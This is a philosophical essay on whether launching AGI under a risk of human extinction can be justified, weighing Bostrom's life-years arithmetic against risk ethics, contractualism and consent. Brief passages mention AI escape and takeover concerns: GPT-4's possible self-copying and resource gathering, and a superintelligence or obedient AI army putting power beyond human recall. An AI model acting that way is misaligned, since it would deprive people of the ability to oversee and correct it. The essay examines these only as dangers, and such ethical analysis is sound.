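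It is less clear that an old person is badly off, since she has little time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to judge this only by the years someone has already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lives. By that measure, people now around 80 in rich countries would be the worst off if recent trends continue, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and a centenarian has already lived longer than most newborns will.

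However, this ranks people by how they would fare without AGI. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives turn out. If a launch kills everyone, a healthy girl who dies at five is far worse off than a woman who dies at 81 waiting for a cure. Giving priority to the worst off would then mean guarding above all against a launch that kills children. So the prioritarian case for haste depends on which ranking is used, and prioritarians can reasonably choose either.

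The view that a full life lasts about seventy years also favours a later date, partly because a prioritarian who holds it would count the young, who may never reach seventy, as worse off than the old. If half of the people who would die during a year's delay were past seventy, and we gave their deaths no weight, a fall in risk of only 0.38 percentage points would justify the delay.

Bostrom objects that people tire of illness and loneliness, not of life itself, and he is probably right. But one can agree that another seventy healthy years would be good for an 80-year-old and still think that a five-year-old has a stronger claim to her first seventy.

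Bostrom's claim that concern for relatives roughly cancels out depends on grandparents and grandchildren caring about each other equally. Many grandparents would give up far more for a grandchild than they would want the grandchild to give up for them. Bostrom himself notes that a prioritarian who gives extra weight to the old must also give some to their loved ones, most of whom are younger. He expects this to move the best date for AGI only slightly later.

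### Saying it openly

One participant in an online discussion said he wanted to balance caution against recklessness so that AGI would arrive at the last possible moment before he and those close to him died. He suspected that many others secretly wanted the same, though he knew that people tended to find the wish sociopathic. He also recognized that making it policy would mean negotiating over who gets left behind, with no way to compensate them.

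Some participants agreed with him, and one had no interest in a glorious future without the people he loved. Others said that most decent people would give their lives to save civilisation. One person doubted this, because people who have never faced death may not know what they are offering. A self-described egoist also rejected the trade, because he benefited from cooperating with other people and did not want to wreck what they shared.

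The participant pointed out that most people already care far more about themselves and their families than about distant generations. This is weak support for the claim that people may favor their own interests. Scheffler defends such a permission partly by appealing to how much people naturally care about their own projects, but Kagan warns that we can't call something permissible merely because people will do it anyway.

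A better defence is that everyone alive would share the benefit, so he would not be sacrificing other people's lives for his own immortality alone. But his preferred date would still depend on his own circumstances. A man whose parents are 95 would pick a much earlier year than a man whose parents are 50, and a stranger has no reason to accept either. His honesty counts in his favour. If an adviser wants AGI soon because of her own failing heart, the people she advises should know. They should also remember that someone else may want the same date because he thinks the risk is low.

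Many people find it easier to talk about their families than about themselves. One advocate of building AGI quickly said that he would probably lose relatives whom it could have saved, and that wanting it soon was not merely selfish because most people have relatives in the same position. Someone asked him whether those relatives would agree to risk human extinction to save themselves, and expected the answer to be no. Others have favored caution despite what they stood to lose. One man considered the question while his wife was dying and still concluded that the risks were too great, though his answer doesn't show whether she would have agreed.

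Suppose a grandmother has seven children and grandchildren. AGI now would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, while AGI in ten years, too late for her, would carry a 3% risk. Leaving aside ordinary deaths during the wait, AGI now gives her a 90% chance of a much longer life but raises each descendant's risk of being killed by seven percentage points, which averages out to about half a death among the seven. Some grandmothers might accept that, but many would be appalled.

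Families should ask elderly relatives who are well enough whether they would want an early AGI launch, rather than guess. In the study of hospital patients aged 80 or over that Bostrom cites, the people who would have made decisions for the patients consistently underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time for better health. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. So a son who is sure that his mother would refuse an early launch for other people's sake may be as mistaken as one who is sure that she would want it at any price.

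## Imposing a risk of death on other people

A son can ask his mother what risk she would accept. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who also asks first. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver hates waiting and asks whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, but you work out that it carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so in real life you would say no.

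Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI did soon afterwards. He also lists some differences, each of which he thinks gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The odds in the taxi are known, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The stakes are also far higher with AI, which could do much more good than saving five minutes and could kill eight billion people instead of four. And the driver asked his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

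In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, until somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. It is reasonable to take small doubts more seriously when a mistake would be fatal.

The higher stakes less clearly support restraint. If the passengers have 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens their lives by about 146 days on average, or about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. If an AGI launch carried the same risk but gave everyone ten more years, each of them would gain about 25 times as much time as they lost on average. A closer comparison would put a woman with a heart attack in the back seat and the hospital across the canal. She might beg the driver to jump while the other passengers begged him not to. But a company can't use this comparison to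 defend releasing a slightly better chatbot unless the release would bring treatment closer for people like her.

The driver's question matters too, though whether a yes would make the jump acceptable is an issue of consent. People also impose risks on others every day without asking, and many of those risks seem acceptable.

### Why we can't forbid every risk

Anyone who drives to the shops puts pedestrians in some danger. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, people commonly have the intuition that driving is wrong with a 1 in 10 chance of running somebody over but acceptable with a chance of 1 in a billion. If we each had a right not to have our risk of death raised at all, nobody could drive in a town where anyone else lived. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder warns that such a right would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, and he thinks we need a qualified right that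 also takes account of the rights of the person imposing the risk.

An alternative rule, allowing any risk with a large enough expected benefit, would permit driving but ignores how the risk is divided among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which we must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. On average, the first option kills 0.9 people and the second kills one. Anyone who considers only the totals must therefore choose the first, putting one person in grave danger to save an average of 0.1 lives. The same reasoning could justify killing that person outright if enough other people stood to gain.

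### Limits, payments and exchanges

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could supply a limit on how large a risk people may impose on others, though such a limit seems an obvious compromise. Stealing a penny or a pin violates someone's rights even though the loss is tiny, so it is hard to see why a tiny chance of a serious harm should be exempt. A fixed limit would also permit playing Russian roulette on a stranger if the revolver had enough chambers. Nozick thought this was wrong because the game produces nothing of value and isn't an ordinary and important part of anyone's life. Launching AGI falls somewhere between roulette and driving, because it might produce a great deal of value but hardly anyone needs to launch it to lead a normal life.

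We could lower the limit as the harm grows. If a driver may take a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one pedestrian, a strictly proportional rule would allow only about one chance in eight billion billion of killing everyone. Even crossing the street might break that rule. Häggström points out that any walk has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. So the limit for extinction must be looser than a strictly proportional one, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much looser.

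Nozick also thought that people may sometimes cross others' boundaries if they compensate them for the damage, although some acts could be banned anyway because everyone would live in fear of them. Nobody could be compensated after extinction, so a company launching AGI would have to pay people beforehand for exposing them to the risk. If we value a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or about $820 trillion for everyone alive. Even at a tenth of that value per life, the total would be $82 trillion. No company could pay that, though one that really could abolish disease might argue that its cures were the payment.

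Hansson has a different answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but this right gives way when the risks are part of a fair exchange. For example, I may endanger you by driving because you may do the same to me, and we both benefit from being able to drive. People can exchange different risks and benefits, as long as the whole system is equitable and works to the advantage of each person exposed.

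AGI currently fits Hansson's view badly. A farmer in Malawi can't impose a similar risk on others in return, so she has to get benefits in exchange. If the new drugs never reach her clinic, she is risking her life for people in richer countries. A company could improve matters by guaranteeing her the treatments and setting aside money to deliver them. A government that banned AGI would owe her something under the same test, because she could lose a cure and gain only protection from a danger she may think small. Both sides could therefore work on compensating people like her, as well as arguing about the probability of catastrophe.

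### Judging a risk before and after

Contractualists think that moral rules should be ones that everyone has reason to accept. Requiring everyone's actual agreement would be too strict, since one resident could stop all the traffic in her town by refusing. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls instead imagined people choosing rules without knowing who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi's choosers assume that they are equally likely to be anyone, so they pick whatever is best on average, which again allows some people to lose heavily for the sake of others. Rawls's choosers have no idea how likely they are to be any particular person, so they protect whoever is worst off.

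Scanlon's later version of contractualism does not assume this ignorance. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare individuals' complaints one by one instead of adding them up, so a thousand people's headaches never outweigh one person's death.

How we measure a complaint about a risk then matters. Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends contractualism, would measure it by what the risk does to a person's prospects beforehand. Other contractualists look at the people who end up harmed. Suppose a hundred people each have 40 years left to live, and a treatment would give 99 of them ten more years but kill the other at once. Nobody knows who would die.

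Beforehand, each person can expect 40 more years of life without the treatment and 49.5 with it (99% of 50). Everyone's prospects improve by 9.5 years, so nobody has a complaint. Afterwards, one person has lost 40 years and nobody else has gained more than ten. The treatment looks wrong if we compare her loss with each other person's gain separately, because her loss is much larger than any of them.

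If a blood test shows that the victim will be Tom, he is certain to die with the treatment, so Frick's approach now forbids it. Critics find it odd that doctors could make the treatment permissible by throwing away the test. Defenders usually reply that, without the test, the doctors can honestly tell every patient that the treatment is a good bet for her.

Frick's approach is favourable to AGI when the risk is low. Suppose a dying man has one year left and AGI would give him ten more, while a child has 70 years left and will never benefit from the cures AGI brings. At a 1% risk, launching AGI would take about eight months of life from the child on average, while a ban would deprive the man of almost ten years. His complaint is far stronger than hers, even if a billion other children could make the same complaint as her, because Frick's approach doesn't allow different people's complaints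 to be added together. Her complaint becomes stronger than his only when the risk is above about 12%.

A test that looks at victims can be much stricter than one that looks at each person's risk. In the medical example, each patient has only a 1% chance of dying, but somebody will certainly die. With AGI, the chance that somebody dies in the catastrophe is the same as each person's chance, since the catastrophe kills everyone or no one. The two tests therefore give the same answer about extinction if we count a possible victim's complaint in proportion to the chance that there will be such a victim. They give different answers about an AI disaster that would certainly kill some people and spare the rest.

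If we refused to reduce a complaint just because it may never arise, then building AGI would be wrong at any risk of death, however small, and so would driving.

Hansson observes that societies pay far more to rescue trapped miners, or to save a patient who needs a new heart, than to prevent an equal number of deaths among people nobody can name. The dying man resembles the miners because we know who he is, and he can appear on television. Nobody can identify a particular victim of an extra 1% risk, but if AGI goes wrong, the victims will include everyone we know.

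### Killing 97% of people to help 3%

One reader objected that Bostrom's arithmetic also favours killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The difference between a shared gamble and a certain sacrifice matters here, because the objection relies on a footnote in which Bostrom says that we could treat the probability of catastrophe as the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people.

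The reader had answers for people who thought the massacre was worse. If it seemed unfair, the victims could be chosen at random, and if it split up families, whole families could be chosen together. The reader also argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the gamble even more horrible than the massacre, because the massacre would leave 3% of humanity, about 250 million people, who could rebuild.

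Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with 40 years left should want a launch once the risk is down to 32%. Launching at that point is equivalent, in the same sense, to killing 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom denied that he had called a 97% risk acceptable. He also replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the results are equally good or bad. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, and that some people care about the outcomes.

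The point about outcomes is a good one. The survivors of the massacre owe their long lives to the people who died, but if the gamble fails, nobody benefits from anyone's death. So someone can consistently think the massacre is a greater crime and the gamble a greater disaster. The other point is less convincing. "Allowing progress to continue" is a fair description of a government that declines to ban AGI, but not of a company that builds and launches it. Even so, the company isn't trying to kill anyone, while the massacre's organiser is. The reader has shown that adding up years of life can't settle whether a launch is permissible, and Bostrom agrees. It doesn't follow that launching AGI at a 32% risk is as wicked as murdering 2.6 billion people.

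### When the risk-taker is in the car too

The taxi driver would die in the crash with his passengers, and the staff of a company whose AGI killed everyone would die too. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it is poor evidence that the risk is small. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25%, and Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but Anthropic and OpenAI both kept developing AI.

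People exposed to the same risk can have different amounts to lose. A 60-year-old founder who launches AGI might be risking 22 years of his own life and 75 years of a small girl's. If the launch succeeds, he may become famous and enormously rich as well as healthy. She would gain only the health, which she may not have needed for decades. Odds that are good for him could be terrible for her, so his willingness to accept them is little evidence that she should.

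Some people at AI companies also think that a rival would take the risk if they didn't. If that is true, their own launch adds less to the danger than it seems to. But five companies could all make this argument, and then nobody would take responsibility for the risk they create together. Häggström compares the argument to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He thinks the argument explains what the companies do but doesn't excuse it.

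A company may reply that the people it endangers also stand to gain. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an online essay from 2023, responds with an example in which a stranger drags a short-sighted man into an alley, drugs him and performs laser eye surgery on him. The operation succeeds, but the man is still furious because he could have died and was given no choice.

This case shows that a benefit doesn't make it acceptable to force something on a person who could easily have been asked. If the man had refused, the stranger could have operated on somebody else. Launching AGI is different because nobody can give it only to volunteers, and stopping it for the man in the alley also stops it for the dying man. A better comparison would be adding a chemical to a town's only water supply. Officials sometimes do that for people's health, but they need good evidence that it is safe, and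 the benefit has to reach the people who drink the water.

The benefits of AGI might not reach everyone who bears the risk. If only half the world received the cures, a 1% probability of catastrophe would mean about 41 million expected deaths among the other half, who would get no medical benefit. They might gain in other ways, such as through cheaper food, but a company would need to show that they would.

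### The Faust parameter

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2% because he thought the hope of AI saving us from the many other threats to our survival was worth that risk.

A 2% risk of killing everyone means 164 million expected deaths. Even one chance in a million would mean about 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He leaves open whether such a small risk is always wrong, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He doesn't give a figure for the risk he would accept, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

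Aaronson's reason is more plausible if the other threats are large and AI would remove them. If everything else together had a 10% chance of wiping us out this century, and AGI would cut that to 1%, accepting a 2% risk from AGI would lower the total to about 3%. If the other threats came to only 1%, accepting that 2% would raise the total risk even if AGI removed them completely. The name "Faust parameter" is also slightly misleading, because Faust staked his own soul, whereas Aaronson's 2% is a risk to everybody's lives. Someone whose own limit is 0.1% has no obvious reason to defer to his.

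Häggström also warns against applying the number to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every version of every rival. With independent risks, the chance of surviving them all falls like this:

| Number of releases | Survival at 2% each | Survival at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
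| 35 | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, we would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. Companies would also have to share that 2%, because five companies that each allowed themselves 2% would create a combined risk of nearly 10%.

The risks may not be independent. If the 2% is the chance that the whole method of building these systems has a flaw that would show up at once, then surviving the first release would be good evidence that the next one is safe, and the total risk might hardly rise. But if the danger comes from greater ability, a harmless weak model is little evidence about a strong one, and the risk could grow with each release. The figure of 35 illustrates a mistake in reasoning and does not predict when anyone will die.

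Häggström thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. This demand is sensible, but developers may be unable to meet it through testing alone. No finite set of tests can cover everything a model will encounter, and the company has to run the model to test it, which exposes the testers before anybody knows whether the model is safe.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a similar argument in law. It argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off preventing a serious and irreversible harm. Lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires, and it sets no threshold for how small a risk must be before states may allow it. A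 patient could also appeal to the right to life when asking for faster progress towards a cure.

### The first atomic test

People have faced a choice like this at least once before. In 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project were about to test the first atomic bomb, in a test called Trinity, and some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, most of the physicists thought it wouldn't, and three of them looked into the question more closely. Their report found ignition very unlikely, but its last sentence said that the argument was complicated, that good experiments were lacking, and that more work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July. (The report carries the date 1946, so it is weak evidence of what anyone had read on the morning of the test.)

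The atmosphere didn't ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have, but that doesn't show that the decision was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes officials who send a very heavy load over a weak bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but most people would say that the officials should have reinforced it first. Similarly, the fact that everyone has survived each AI release so far doesn't prove that the companies were entitled to take the risk.

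Hansson points out that, for everyone except the experts, the largest part of a risk may be the possibility that the experts are wrong. This could be true of Trinity even if the calculated risk was minute. Suppose the physicists had calculated a one-in-a-billion chance of ignition, but there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that they had made a serious mistake, and such a mistake would have meant a 1% chance of ignition. The true risk would have been about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

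The scientists were also working in wartime. Germany had surrendered, so the fear of a German bomb, which had prompted the project, no longer applied, but the war with Japan continued. AI companies have competitors, and some have military customers, but so far they have not faced anything quite like a world war.

Häggström sees a similarity between the physicists' report and the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that "further research is needed", but released it anyway. The physicists were better placed in one respect, because they had a single question about how air behaves at high temperatures and the answer held for every later bomb of the kind, whereas AI developers have to repeat their assessment for each new model.

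### Is launching AGI an act of aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that deploying AGI would be aggression, a stronger accusation than recklessness. Its first reason is that most people would consider somebody else's decision to risk human extinction an attack on them. Even AGI that did exactly what its makers wanted would change the world in ways that many people don't want, because it would give the makers' values an overwhelming advantage over everybody else's. So people, institutions and perhaps nuclear-armed countries may go to extremes to stop AGI, whether or not it is safe.

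The essay illustrates this with a button that launches a safe and powerful AGI. Before you may press it, each of the world's eight billion people hears what the button will do and receives a gun and permission to shoot you. The essay guesses that you would be dead before the hundredth person had a turn.

That may well be true, but predicting what people would do doesn't show that they would be right to do it. Almost nothing important could pass the same test. If the button banned AGI forever, some of those eight billion people would be dying of diseases that AGI might have cured, and a few of them would surely shoot too.

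Critics of the essay replied that industrialisation also transformed the lives of people who had no say in it, and that most of us are glad it happened. They doubted that one company's values would win, since rivals could sell AGI that does whatever the customer wants. They also argued that inventors aren't to blame for every later use of their inventions, just as the Wright brothers aren't to blame for bombing raids.

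The essay's defence was that it mainly concerned a very sudden leap to superintelligence, in which whoever is first gains power before anyone else can respond. In that case, the comparison with factories and aeroplanes is weak. An army of obedient AI systems would not strike or mutiny, as workers and soldiers could. Some people also already discuss how AGI would let them control the future, which the Wright brothers didn't do with their aeroplane. If progress is slower and many companies have similar systems, the critics are more persuasive, and the accusation depends mostly on the risk of extinction.

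Even then, "aggression" may be the wrong word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes deliberately doing harm from throwing a brick off a high building without checking whether anyone is underneath. A company that wants to cure cancer and accepts a risk to everyone is more like the careless brick-thrower. If people warn him that the street is full and he throws the brick anyway, he is much worse than careless, but he still isn't aiming at anyone. A company that launched AGI in order to rule other people would be aiming at them, so the essay's use of "aggression" seems accurate in that case.

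## Individual consent when nobody can opt out

The short-sighted man in the alley would have had little to complain about if the stranger had asked first and he had said yes. Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. It can turn an assault into an operation, or a theft into a loan. This holds even when the act is unwise. If a patient freely agrees to a dangerous operation and dies of it, her surgeon hasn't wronged her. If everyone on Earth freely agreed to the launch of AGI, most complaints about the risk would lose their force.

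### What makes a yes count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three conditions for valid consent: the person must be competent to decide, understand what she is agreeing to, and agree voluntarily. She also needs a real power to refuse. In medicine, one patient can refuse an operation that several doctors recommend, and a Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life.

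Most adults are competent to decide about AGI, and they may be able to give informed consent even though nobody knows what it would do. Volunteers in the first trial of a drug can't know all its side effects either, and ethicists generally accept that their consent can be informed. The volunteers need to know what the researchers know, including how little that is. An adult who has heard that estimates of the danger from AI run from 2% to 70%, and who still wants to go ahead, may be informed enough to consent.

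Few people have heard even that much, and those who have may misjudge it. According to the encyclopedia, volunteers in medical trials tend to overestimate the benefits to themselves and play down the risks. Someone who hopes that AGI will cure her is probably at least as prone to this. Some experiences may also change a person's values so deeply that she can't grasp them beforehand, and living for 1,400 years is presumably one of them. (Some philosophers think she can still consent if she knows how poorly she understands what is coming.)

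Better explanations could partly solve the problem with information, but they can't give anyone the power to refuse. Suppose a company plans to launch AGI and asks a woman whether she agrees, but will go ahead even if she says no. If she says yes, her answer may be sincere and well informed, but it is only an opinion, because the launch doesn't depend on her permission. She may have little ground for complaint afterwards, since she got what she wanted, but a neighbour who said no has plenty.

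Participants in medical research may withdraw at any point, but nobody could withdraw from a world with AGI. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can normally hand power to an institution because they can monitor it and take the power back. A superintelligence might understand people far better than they understand it, so if they agreed to put one in charge, they might never again be in a position to make that kind of agreement.

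A refusal has to meet much lower standards than consent does. The encyclopedia describes a patient who turns down safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. Doctors still may not force the surgery on him. So a company can't dismiss its opponents because many of them misunderstand AI. Someone who objects because he wrongly believes that every expert predicts extinction still hasn't consented.

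### Eight billion vetoes

Rost mentions prominent researchers who argue that developing superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity is an impermissible imposition. Taken literally, this requirement would let any one person stop development. Even if only one person in a billion refused, about eight people would be refusing.

In 2006 the philosopher Hansson criticised attempts to carry informed consent over from medicine into engineering and business. He argued that hardly any large project can go ahead if everyone it affects may refuse it. But if they may not refuse, what they give is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", in a phrase that Häggström quotes. Häggström accepts both points. He thinks that universal vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made people rich, and that without them some people bear the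 effects of projects they never agreed to.

Hansson had two further objections. One is that planners often can't say whom a project will affect. With AGI this is easy, at least for people now alive, because it would affect all of them. The other, which he thought the most important, is that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they ought to help shape the alternatives. For example, if a company asks "AGI in 2028, yes or no?", the woman of 80 with a failing heart will say yes and the man of 30 will say no. Both might have preferred a large programme of heart research using much weaker AI, but they can't choose that.

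The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius tried to defend collective consent against the dilemma in 2009. He thinks individual vetoes are sometimes appropriate even in group decisions, but that otherwise each person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. He finds it implausible, for example, that a landowner could veto the use of land that means nothing to him when other people can survive only by using it.

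To apply this to AGI, we would need to measure people's stakes, and different measures give opposite results. The dying man has one year left, and AGI would give him ten more. The child has 70 years left and would never need the cures. At a 5% risk, a launch would lengthen his life by about 9.5 years on average and shorten hers by 3.5, so he should have nearly three times her say. But if we measure the most each could gain or lose, he has ten years at stake and she has 70, so she should have seven times his say.

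Whichever measure we choose, some people will lose the argument and still bear the risk. Varelius's proposal may be a fair way to settle a conflict between people, but Hansson seems right that it is no longer the kind of informed consent that protects a patient.

### The parallel with geoengineering

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, raises nearly the same problem. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles high into the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. This would affect the weather everywhere, so nobody could opt out. Under a set of proposed rules called the Oxford Principles, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

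In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong thinks it practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone geoengineering would affect. Nobody could ask them all, and they would be unlikely to all agree. People can hardly volunteer for something they can't avoid, and those not yet born can't answer. But he denies that this alone makes geoengineering illegitimate. He considers two substitutes, consent implied by what people already do and consent they would give under suitable conditions, and finds serious problems with both. He adds that the kind of consent people demand depends on the kind of democracy they believe in.

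Wong notes that explicit consent is less difficult to get for geoengineering projects whose short-term effects stay mostly within one territory. AGI is a harder case in this respect, because a system capable of killing everyone is as dangerous to people in Peru as to people in the city where it is built. Wong also describes a worry that research creates interests and institutions that push towards deployment, so consent should come before research. The same worry applies to AGI, since a company that has spent billions on building it will not want to leave it switched off.

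Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the world may override a refusal of solar geoengineering when it comes from those who contributed most to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This argument doesn't support overriding opponents of AGI, because they didn't cause the illnesses that AGI might cure. It could support imposing a pause on an AI company that refuses to stop, because the company is a main contributor to the danger that the pause is meant to reduce.

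### Does using a chatbot count as consent?

In Vox in 2024, the journalist Sigal Samuel disputed the claim that the public has agreed to what AI companies are doing because ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch. She argued that many users know little about the downsides of these systems, and that some use them only because they fear falling behind at work. She said that she would avoid the social network X herself if her job allowed it. She added that a person can happily use AI tools for particular tasks and still oppose building AGI.

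Samuel's last point is the strongest, because it applies even to users who are well informed and under no pressure. The Prindle Institute makes a similar point about software assistants. Consent has a limited scope, so lending someone your car for an errand doesn't authorise every journey. Likewise, a father who asks a chatbot to write his shopping list has agreed only to that task. If he knows that his subscription funds AGI research, he may share some responsibility for the result, but his payment doesn't give anyone permission to risk his neighbours' lives.

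Silence can amount to consent. A patient who sees a nurse approaching with a syringe and doesn't protest has agreed to the injection, because everyone knows what holding still means in a hospital. No such convention exists for opening a chatbot. The review *On Estlund's democratic authority* argues more generally that consent so implicit that a person may not realise she is giving it is no substitute for actual consent.

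Companies should also be wary of this argument, because if using AI counted as consent, not using it would presumably count as refusal. A farmer in Malawi who has never opened a chatbot would then have refused, along with billions of others. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Nobody asks the public before selling a new kettle either, which weakens the complaint, but AI, unlike a kettle, may endanger people on other continents who never bought it.

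Another version of tacit consent infers it from the risks people accept elsewhere. If they drive, fly and live near chemical works, perhaps they have implicitly agreed to any new technology that is no more dangerous. Wong objects that this needs an objective way to compare the risks, and that people's values may differ between settings and change over time. A woman who accepts a 5% risk of dying in surgery on her own heart hasn't shown that she would accept a 5% risk to her grandchildren for the same purpose. Wong also warns that the method would let experts infer the public's consent from their own risk tables, without asking anybody.

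### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is permission that people have not given but would give under stated conditions. Doctors need to rely on it when a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious. They can't ask her, they know nothing to suggest she would object, and most people in her position would want treatment, so they treat her.

For AGI, the first difficulty is that people would give different answers. Suppose that a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, that the alternative is never to launch, and that people care only about how long they can expect to live. The highest risk that each should accept is then as follows:

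| | Years left without AGI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of five | 75 | 21% |
| Man of 30 | 50 | 29% |
| Woman of 80 | 9 | 69% |

At a risk of 10%, all three would agree to a launch, and at 80% all three would agree to a ban. At 40%, the girl and the man would refuse the launch while the woman would refuse the ban, so neither policy has everyone's hypothetical consent.

People also differ in how much risk they would take for a longer life, and in whether they want one. The translator who would rather keep her craft would refuse even a risk-free launch of AGI. If hypothetical consent has to be unanimous, people like her can block AGI just as they could with real vetoes. People like the woman of 80 can also block a permanent ban, at almost any level of risk from AGI.

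Harsanyi and Rawls avoid this problem because the people they imagine don't know their own age or health. The woman of 80 may reasonably ask why such a person's choice should bind her, when she knows her own age. Wong raises a related objection. If we trust the imagined choice because the conditions are fair, then fairness justifies it, and we could appeal to fairness directly without mentioning consent. He also doubts that everyone could accept the same conditions for judging a technology that may change what a good human life is, because reasonable people already hold incompatible views about that.

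The comparison with the unconscious patient also fails for a simpler reason, which is that most adults can be asked for their consent. "You would have said yes" is a good explanation only when the person could not have been asked.

### Refusals that might be void

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund starts from the fact that we can have moral obligations we never agreed to, such as helping someone in need. His idea of normative consent builds on this. Consent is void if the person gave it at gunpoint. Estlund suggests that a refusal can also be void, if it was wrong to refuse, and that the moral situation is then the same as if the person had consented.

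Suppose a climber breaks her leg on a mountain path, and the only walker who knows first aid tells another walker to hold the leg still and follow her instructions. He refuses because he wants to finish his lunch. On Estlund's view, he is as bound to follow her instructions as if he had agreed to, because it would be odd if he could escape her authority just by behaving badly.

An advocate of AGI might say the same of people who refuse it. Someone who wanted to stop a nearly riskless cure for everybody out of spite towards billionaires would surely be in the wrong. But a mother who refuses to let a company take a 10% risk with her daughter's life does nothing wrong. To decide whose refusals are void, we would first have to decide whether the launch is justified, which is what consent was supposed to help us settle. The same argument could also void a company's refusal to pause, if the danger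 is great enough to make that refusal wrong.

Using normative consent to defend a launch raises a further problem. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund describes normative consent as a new theory of authority, which concerns when people have a duty to do as they are told. A launch exposes people to danger rather than placing them under orders, and a person's refusal often still rules out exposing them to danger, even when it is wrong of them to refuse. For example, if a father selfishly refuses to donate bone marrow to his daughter, doctors still may not take it by force.

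Normative consent fits an international body with the power to license or halt AGI much better, because such a body would claim authority. A government that refused to join for no good reason might still be bound by the body's decisions. Even there the idea is controversial, and some critics think Estlund gives no convincing reason to believe that citizens have a duty to consent. In *Consent & Its Cousins*, Edmundson (2011) notes that tacit and hypothetical consent have seemed untrue to the idea of willing consent. He argues that consent theories in general don't have enough of the virtues of real consent to justify a duty to obey the state.

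### One switch for the whole ward

Surgery takes for granted that each patient decides only about their own body, and all three substitutes try to do without that condition. Bostrom was describing this usual arrangement when he said that the patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision. If one patient consents to an operation and another refuses, the surgeon can respect both decisions.

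Surgery would resemble AGI if a single switch started an operation on every patient in a ward at once. Some patients might have failing hearts and beg the surgeon to press it, while others had come in with a sprained ankle. The heart patients can consent only to their own operations, so a surgeon who pressed the switch would be operating on the others without permission, however sensible the choice was for those who asked for it.

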